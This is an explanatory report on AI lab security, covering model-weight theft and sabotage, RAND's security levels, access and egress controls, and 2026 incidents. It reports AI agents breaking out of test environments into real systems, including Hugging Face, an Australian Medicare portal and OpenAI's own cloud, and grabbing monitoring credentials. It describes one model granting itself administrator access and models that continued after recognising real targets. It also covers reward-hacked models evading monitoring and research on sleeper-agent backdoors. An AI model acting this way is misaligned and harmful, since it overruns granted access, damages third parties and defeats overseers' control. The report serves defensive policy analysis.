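# Government Oversight of AI Lab Security: Access Controls, Compute Controls and the Insider Threat

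## What do AI companies need to protect, and from whom?

AI lab security means protecting advanced AI systems, and the knowledge and machines behind them, from people who would copy them or tamper with them. The labs are mostly private companies. Those that train models at or near the highest current level of capability are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Governments take an interest because a stolen or corrupted model could hurt people who have no dealings with the company that built it. People disagree about whether this risk justifies binding rules, and whether the rules should apply to the company's conduct or to its computers.

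### How a model comes to exist

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a mathematical structure (the architecture) with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the company feeds it huge quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, amount to one very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters and monitoring before customers use it over the internet.

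AI companies train models on a training cluster, a large group of linked AI chips. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the capacity of a cluster. A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOP per second for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, performs roughly 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster half as large reaches the same total in 200 days.

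Training a frontier model costs far more than copying or running one. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put frontier training runs at close to $1 billion. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A thief who gets the weights, which Anthropic has called "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability", therefore avoids nearly all of the cost.

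The other asset worth stealing is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design ideas behind a model, which are found in code, in documents and in people's heads. They are harder to guard than weights. As RAND pointed out, an architecture is a far smaller piece of information than a weights file, many more researchers and engineers need to know it, and one of them can leave with it memorized. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on the highest level of AI security, noted that a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code. RAND sensibly chose to study weights partly because they are more tractable to secure, but this means that the best-studied asset may not be the most exposed one.

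Some of the most valuable models are ones the public never uses. Every major model spends months inside the company before release, and some stay there. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger system called "Model 2". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on internal models, lists other kinds that companies keep in-house, including versions without refusal training, versions tuned to bring out dangerous abilities, and versions taught to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. Anyone who stole such a model would get it without safeguards. The essay argues that these models need stronger protection than public ones. It credits OpenAI with partly accepting this principle by requiring extra safeguards during development for models that reach, or look likely to reach, its "Critical" capability threshold.

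### Theft and sabotage

Someone who steals a model takes a copy, and the original keeps working, so the company may not notice. The company loses exclusive use of a model it spent a fortune developing, and a competitor can start from where the company finished. The theft also puts other people at risk, because "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards" (Google DeepMind, 2025). A thief can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot see how the copy is used, cut off abusive users or recall it.

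Distillation is a slower way to copy a model that doesn't require access to its weights file. An attacker sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. According to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it involves roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the copy measurably better at high-risk tasks in areas such as coding, cyber-offence or biology. An attacker can do this from an ordinary customer account, so distillation is somewhat peripheral to a debate about clusters and staff.

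Sabotage means secretly damaging or altering a model, its training or its infrastructure, which can be done without taking anything out of the company. The company may waste one or more training runs on a subtly worse system. Thiergart argued that even slow, covert damage could set a developer back substantially. She also argued that a rival with equally good models would gain little by stealing another, but could gain a great deal by sabotaging its competitor's at a decisive moment.

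For everyone else, the danger is relying on a model with hidden behaviour. AI Frontiers cites two experiments in planting such behaviour. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agent" models, which passed safety tests and then misbehaved when a trigger appeared. In 2023 another team steered a model's output by slipping as few as 100 poisoned examples into its training data. These research demonstrations show that hidden behaviour can be planted, but not that an outsider could do it unnoticed inside a frontier developer. The danger grows as companies use models to write code and to help train the next generation of models, because a corrupted model could pass on its faults.

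The two harms also call for different defences. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND counted as an advantage for the defender because it is hard to move that much data out of a building unobserved. A saboteur, however, needs to bring in very little data.

Developers' own documents increasingly address both theft and sabotage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) directs its security measures at "exfiltration or unauthorized modification of model weights", and Anthropic's (2026) policy proposal to governments would count either one as a "critical safety incident". RAND's study left sabotage out, so its scale of protection, which nearly everyone in the field now uses, rates only how well a company resists theft.

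### The attackers

Criminal groups want something to sell or hold for ransom. Rival firms want to save development time, and an insight may be worth more to them than stolen model weights, which they could never admit to running.

States have far more resources than any other attacker. RAND cited press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and a 2023 statement in which the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Those figures indicate the size of the effort, but not how much of it targets AI companies. States also have a wider range of methods than other attackers. They can stockpile "zero-days" (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about), place their own candidates in jobs at the target, and compromise suppliers. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the great majority of top-level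 state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known incidents will understate this threat.

The insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access, whether an employee, a contractor or a member of a supplier's staff, does harm on purpose or by accident. A malicious insider might take design documents to a competitor or damage a system out of resentment. A coerced insider acts under blackmail or threats. A careless insider might leave a storage folder open or fall for a fake login page. Outside attackers often get in through insiders, so RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

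Some security specialists now apply the word "insider" to software as well as people. AI agents inside AI companies hold permissions, write code and start jobs on clusters, and Thiergart argued for treating them as a new type of insider. Anthropic does so in its published safety goals of October 2026, where it writes of watching for concerning behaviour by insiders "both human and AI".

### RAND's five security levels

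RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their judgements to build a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It defined each level by the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
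| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
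| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

The same intelligence agency can appear in two rows because SL4 and SL5 differ in how badly a state wants the target, and a company cannot observe that. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for SL4. It says a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that one "could plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5.

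RAND attached a list of protective measures to each level. Its experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to write requirements for that level, keeps RAND's definition. RAND also said that its lists were for information and were not a compliance regime, meaning binding security requirements with a body to set them, checks on whether they are met, and penalties.

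RAND left insiders out of SL2, though it warned that they were among the biggest risks to a system at that level. It put them in SL3 with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, and has that service's tools and money, is harder to defend against than the insiders SL3 is meant to cover.

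### Where the companies stand

Developers have disclosed only a little about their own security, some of it in their own terms. Google's terms are close to RAND's. In August 2025, AI Frontiers quoted the company's document on its Gemini 2.5 model as saying that its security had "been aligned with RAND SL2". The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google DeepMind added a heightened standard called "Security Level 2+" in April 2026, but found that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement.

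In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to protect the weights of its stronger models against most non-state attackers, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded states that use novel attack methods and "sophisticated insiders". A footnote defines the latter as any insiders, whatever their skill, who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them, so the exclusion covers the staff who are best placed to take the weights. According to the blogger, Anthropic kept both exclusions in its August 2026 report and said that no frontier developer currently met the higher bar of protecting against both groups.

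Outsiders' estimates are somewhat higher but rest on less evidence. In May 2025 Thiergart gave what she described as her own estimate, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts the companies "broadly" at SL3 and notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one measure from the SL4 list, a rule that only pre-approved software may run on staff devices. The two estimates don't establish a trend, because they come from different people judging from partial information. The later one is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own words, because RAND's SL3 includes insiders, and reducing the number of people with access to the weights is central to it. A company that excludes those people from its threat model has not, by its own description, fully reached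 SL3, however many of the listed measures it has in place.

Anthropic gives three reasons the gap could widen, according to the blogger's account: new computing sites come online at providers whose security varies, AI abilities improve faster than defences do, and every legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities that a company closes makes stealing the weights more attractive. Anthropic has published a target of July 2027 for broadly hardening its internal systems. In May 2026 it doubted that networks isolated from the outside world were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolation soon. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic has recommended that the whole industry reach SL4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic has also conceded that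 some countermeasures it once envisaged for later models, such as high robustness against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company alone.

### Two routes for regulation

A government could set rules for the company's internal security, such as who may access the weights, what the company must log, how it screens staff and when it must report a breach. These rules can cover every asset described above, including insights, and can address both theft and sabotage. Their weakness is that they mostly regulate permissions and habits that an inspector can see only if the company reveals them.

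The other route is compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and clusters that it needs. A law could make a large training cluster a controlled asset, so that its owner must register it, secure it or hold a licence for it. Clusters are physical, expensive and few, which makes them far easier to find than an idea. But hardware controls do less against the theft of weights than the theft of insights, because someone who steals insights still needs a large cluster to train a model, while someone who steals weights needs only enough chips to run it. A licence also does nothing about a careless engineer inside the licensed building unless it carries security conditions, in which case the two routes overlap. Finally, a compute threshold that catches every dangerous model today could miss some later, because, as Anthropic warns in its policy proposal, the FLOP needed to train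 one may fall over time.

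## What security failures have happened inside frontier AI companies?

Few security failures at frontier AI developers are publicly known. Before the summer of 2026, the people responsible were a hacker, a Google engineer and some users who got in through a contractor. Since July 2026, most disclosures have concerned AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that entered computer systems without authorisation. The cases differ widely in how much anyone lost and in whether a government heard about them.

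### OpenAI's internal messages, 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, obtained private information about the company's technology. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in the New York Times. In his account, the hacker read a forum where employees discussed their newest work but did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not disclose the breach publicly, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. They did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

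OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it reached its conclusion without asking intelligence agencies, which can identify intruders using information that a company lacks. The loss is also hard to estimate. Engineers' conversations about what works contain algorithmic insights and are poorly guarded, and nobody outside the company can check how much the hacker learned from the forum.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

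Linwei Ding's case is the best documented of these, because it went to trial. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded to a personal account thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a training cluster. Prosecutors said he avoided detection by first copying the text into the notes app on his work laptop and converting it to PDF. During the same period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founding another.

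Google became suspicious of Ding in December 2023, when it detected an upload he had made from China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. Its staff only then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was about 19 months old. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024.

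Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. They later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended or known to benefit a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

Although Google has one of the most experienced security teams in the industry, an employee with ordinary access took documents from the company for most of a year. Unlike stolen weights, the documents were of little use to anyone who couldn't afford to build a computing cluster.

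### Access to Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On the day the programme launched, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this perhaps the most significant of the company's recent lapses, but does not say who noticed, how long the group had access or when any government learned of it.

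People who reach a hosted model can use it but do not hold its weights, and the company can cut off their access. The harm from this unauthorized access was therefore easier to contain than the harm from a theft of the weights would have been. The access still undermined the limited release, which depends on the developer knowing who is using the model. Outside partners have been a weak point before. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers, and Meta had no way to get them back.

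The month before, a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic had revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The essay treats all three incidents as signs of a low baseline of security. That seems fair for the contractor's access but less so for the other two, since a company can be careless with its website and still guard its model weights well.

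### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and OpenAI determined it had been there since about 28 September. The recorder's contents were encrypted. The room often hosted discussions of unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government.

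OpenAI alerted the FBI and fired an engineer who had worked there since July 2025. He was arrested on 9 October, and the prosecutors' complaint became public on 13 October, when he first appeared in court. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. All claims about him here are allegations in that complaint, not court findings.

There is quite a lot of evidence against the engineer, most of it circumstantial. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that cameras recorded him near the room, which he had no authority to enter, about half a dozen times in September. He had also used an office software tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. The room had no camera when the device was placed there. OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly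 filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The complaint alleges that he later left a bag unattended in another room with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the arrested man had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not mention conversations, which are what a microphone would record. Officials described the arrest in terms of foreign threats and national security, but he is not charged with espionage, and the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with a recording.

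The device went undetected for about two days, compared with 19 months for Ding's uploads. That is more reassuring if staff found it in a routine sweep than if they found it by luck. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. OpenAI did have a rule barring the engineer from the room, but if the allegations are true, it did not stop him.

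### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws on their own. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters that protect its public products. The test environment had no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents got out through a flaw unknown to the software's vendor, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Two models took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

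The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached accounts on several other services.

Both companies claim some credit for detection. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally. Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped the agents on its own servers, and was already reconstructing events when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause the following week, on 21 July.

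Five weeks later, OpenAI published a technical report that made OpenAI's role look worse. According to Axios's summary, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission around late May and using a software repository as an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same message board. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

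The report also disclosed a breach of OpenAI itself. On 19 July, two days before OpenAI's first public statement, agents escaped the machine hosting their test environment and gained administrator-level control over part of the company's cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a separate test that day, another model found signing keys left over from earlier agent activity and used them to give itself a new administrator credential. For a company trying to guard its weights, this is arguably more alarming than the breach of Hugging Face, because an intruder with that access could disable security monitoring.

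In its disclosure, OpenAI named the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research as outside reviewers, but did not mention any report to a government. The FBI declined to comment at the time, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

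### Anthropic's test runs

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

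In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious code that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The third case involved one company's web application.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April 2026, and Anthropic found all three by 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, then told the public on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything either. Its post does not mention telling a government.

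On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past repeated blocks and into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service while researching public spending on medicines, rather than during a hacking test. Australian officials cited by the AI Incident Database said that the agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, and that they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI did not notify the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia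 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

The direct harm appears to have been small, but the delay matters more, because a government did not know for about three months that someone else's software had been inside its systems. In September, Nextgov, a news site covering government technology, reported similar incidents at American agencies. It said OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

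### Are the agents insiders, or were the tests badly built?

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in June 2026 that governments should treat AI models as insider risks (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*). The paper starts from the US government's definition of an insider threat, which requires authorised access and harm but not malice. AI models now have access to classified networks and sensitive data. In experiments, models have lied about their actions, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. But most insider-risk programmes refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software.

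The memo concerns government agencies and their contractors, and it acknowledges that bad behaviour in a contrived experiment may not carry over to real use. Thiergart and Anthropic both go further and apply the argument to AI companies.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, had already made a similar argument based on the study of personnel security. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and propose replacing "person" with "entity". But they are wary of attributing intentions to AI. They discuss an experiment in which a model traded shares on an inside tip and then hid its reasons from its manager, and they think the wording of its instructions can explain this without any human-like wish to deceive.

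The incidents of 2026 only partly fit the insider description. For Hugging Face, the Australian government and the three organisations that Claude models broke into, these were outside attacks, because none of them had given the agents involved any access. The clearest insider case occurred on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, when agents that the company had placed inside a test environment used that position to take over part of its infrastructure. This case is also the most directly relevant to the theft or sabotage of a model.

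In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Satya Thallam (2026) blames the failures on faulty testing environments, not on models outsmarting their keepers, and argues that long-standing cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. Thallam sees the remedy as the same whether or not the models are as dangerous as their makers claim, and suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. The experts cited by Johnson (2026) in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* also think that established security practice can largely control the risk. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about rogue AI pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes.

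Much of the companies' own evidence supports Thallam. Anthropic listed ordinary measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely: checking that the environment is sealed before starting, watching the logs as the test runs, and reading the transcripts afterwards. It later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but people decided to carry on. That was a failure of incident response, a problem the security profession already knows.

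Some cases fit the diagnosis less well. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that no checklist could have named in advance, although good monitoring would still have limited the damage. In the British institute's test, no barrier failed, because the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. The Australian case involved a research task, so a better-built hacking test would have made no difference.

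In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed operational security, but added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but did not stop in any of them. A newer research model did stop once it realised this, but that is weak evidence of improvement because there were only three models, each in a different situation.

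Both companies suspect that training contributed to the incidents. OpenAI found that some training runs had rewarded agents for getting results by breaking into parts of their environment. To test the effect of such rewards, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's publicly available models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents.

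In practice, Apollo and Thallam would ask a company for many of the same things, such as limited permissions, sealed environments and monitoring that someone acts on. They differ more on how strong those defences must be. Thallam's standards are enough if agents mostly use access that somebody left open. They may not be enough if agents can find flaws unknown to the vendor, because a test environment must then contain a skilled attacker who starts inside it. The Hugging Face breach suggests that OpenAI's models could already find such flaws by July 2026, so the comparison with insiders is useful even to someone who doubts that the models have intentions.

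### The record and its gaps

| Case | What failed | Who noticed, and how soon | What was lost | When the government knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, early 2023 | Security of the internal messaging system | OpenAI, by April 2023 | Employees' discussions of new technology | OpenAI did not tell the FBI |
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Monitoring of an employee's uploads | Google, about 19 months after the first upload | Thousands of pages on chips and cluster software | By early January 2024 |
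| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Control of a contractor's access | Not stated | Control over who used a restricted model | Not stated |
| Recording device, OpenAI, September 2026 (alleged) | Control of a conference room | OpenAI staff, after about two days | Possibly conversations; OpenAI saw no sign of stolen weights, code or customer data | Between 30 September and 9 October 2026 |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation of a test; response to early warnings | Hugging Face and OpenAI, weeks after the first warnings | Credentials, internal data and four code repositories; 956 OpenAI secrets exposed | No date in OpenAI's disclosure |
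| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Limits on what an agent would try | Not stated | Non-public files; no known personal data | September 2026 |
| Anthropic test runs, from April 2026 | Internet access left open; weak monitoring | Anthropic, up to about three months later | Credentials and several hundred rows of data | No notice mentioned in Anthropic's disclosure |
| UK AI Security Institute test, reported August 2026 | Control of a model with internet access | The institute | Not stated | A government body ran the test |

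The table includes no case of a spy agency stealing a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence of safety, because a company may not notice that its weights have been copied and, as RAND's experts pointed out, top-level state operations rarely become public. The companies' defences are also not built to stop this kind of attacker, so they might well fail to detect one. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was fully at SL3.

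The table also doesn't include cases of people sabotaging models. In the best-known public example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. ByteDance noticed because the training visibly went wrong. Sabotage that made a model only slightly worse, or gave it a hidden behaviour, would be much harder to notice.

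The number of known cases also depends on whether anyone looks for them. Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that it was unsurprising that so few AI insiders had been found, since nobody was actively searching for them. Anthropic then found its three incidents within about a day of starting to search. Its review provides one of the few rates available, six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. But that rate comes from hacking tests run without the usual safeguards, and it doesn't cover agents doing everyday work, let alone employees.

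Companies mostly decide for themselves which security failures to disclose, and OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion from the public for over a year until a newspaper reported it. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the incidents in the table, which may reflect worse security, closer press attention or more willingness to look for incidents and disclose them. The public record doesn't show which of these explanations is right, so it is a poor basis for ranking developers or judging whether the problem is growing.

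## Which controls limit what an insider can take or sabotage?

Most people who work on a frontier model need to use its weights, but few need a copy of them. Access controls are the rules and technical limits on which people and programs may reach weights, code and clusters. They let a researcher run a model or train it further without being able to take a copy of its weights.

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. A strong defence against one does little against another, so a company with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen if someone leaves a second copy on a badly protected server.

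### Copies, people and approvals

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies of the weights. At SL2, RAND recommends storing them only on servers, never on laptops, and either blocking stray copies or regularly searching the company's network for them. At SL3, the weights sit in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot make another copy for themselves. Anyone who needs a new full copy, for instance to open another data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

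The company then reduces the number of people with access and lets permissions lapse unless someone renews them. RAND's figures for SL3 are 20 people who can copy the weights, 50 who can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 who can run their own code on them with limited output. These figures are judgements, and RAND's experts disagreed about them. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

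Many more people can use the weights if they go through a restricted interface. Customers and most staff can send text to the model and get text back. Researchers who train the model further can use two narrow functions, one that runs the model on their inputs and one that sends error signals back through it, neither of which returns the weights. The security team has to review such functions carefully, because even one that returns a single weight per call gives away the whole model if someone calls it often enough. RAND noted that many existing ways of working give the user all the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model).

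Two-person approval protects the interface itself. SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no override that lets one person force a change through. SL4 adds a delay between proposal and approval, for example 24 hours. Without the delay, an intruder who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. Two-person approval is weaker against two insiders who work together, or a reviewer who approves whatever a colleague sends.

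### Limits on data leaving the cluster

A company can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. If the company caps outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day, copying it takes 1,000 days.

A bandwidth cap slows a theft even if nobody notices the theft. At SL4, RAND wants the hardware to enforce the cap, for example with cables that cannot carry more data, because an intruder who controls a server can change a software setting.

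But a thief may not need the whole file. Keeping only 4 bits of each parameter could still leave a decent model, and part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the 1,000 days to 100. The table makes the same assumption for RAND's own suggested limits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move 1 terabyte | Time to move a tenth of it |
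|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second (no cap) | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| SL3 example: 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL5 limit is surprisingly loose for a model of this size because it is a fixed amount, which would equal 5% a year only for a 12-terabyte model. But it applies to an otherwise isolated network where several people must approve each transfer, and the SL4 limit on network connections still applies. The SL3 figure is the tightest, but it covers only one kind of access to one server, whereas the SL4 figure covers all connections together.

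RAND also suggests an SL3 allowance of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take a tenth of the 1-terabyte file. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months, so the number of accounts matters as much as the size of the allowance.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about caps on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both could be right about different kinds of work. A gigabyte holds roughly 300,000 pages of plain text, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers but far too little for a service with millions of customers or for engineers who need to move whole models between sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that a cap works only if the weights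 are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a company otherwise needs a different control.

### Encrypted processing and tamper-proof logs

Encrypting stored weights is routine, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, and someone who controls the server might read them then. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of the processor that even the server's operating system cannot read. In RAND's version for SL4, the decryption key never leaves the sealed part, which runs only code that the company has audited and signed. That code can output only the model's answers.

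The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not ready for production on AI chips, and it did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes only partial progress by March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial products still came with no guarantee against physical attack. A series of individually authorised operations can also leak data when combined. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip check the order of tasks as well as each task.

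Logs are useful against an insider only if the insider cannot edit them. RAND recommends recording who accessed the weights from SL1 onwards, and from SL2 keeping a log that people can add to but not change. At SL4, log entries pass through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, to a network with no other connections. An intruder who takes over the main network can falsify new entries but cannot erase old ones. That protection would have been valuable at OpenAI in July 2026, when escaped agents could read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

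Someone also has to act on the logs. At SL4 every communication must match a known and understood pattern, and anything else raises an alert. This may not be feasible across a whole cluster, and RAND concedes that a company may have to choose where to apply it. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an American think tank's analysis of gaps in existing standards, warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate IT may not cope with the volume of data in AI computing. It adds that companies will hesitate to stop a suspicious job because idle chips are expensive.

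### Staff vetting and physical security

At SL3, the company runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, more thorough screening of those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. SL4 adds a reliability programme like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, with some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counter-intelligence agencies. The company also vets investors at SL4, since they might press it to weaken its security. RAND acknowledges that it is unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, although some kinds of test deter it.

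Vetting works less well against people who become a threat after joining. RAND points out that a foreign agency can pose as someone else and invent a purpose that an employee would support, such as making AI companies more open or slowing AI down. An honest employee could therefore pass every check and still unknowingly help the agency.

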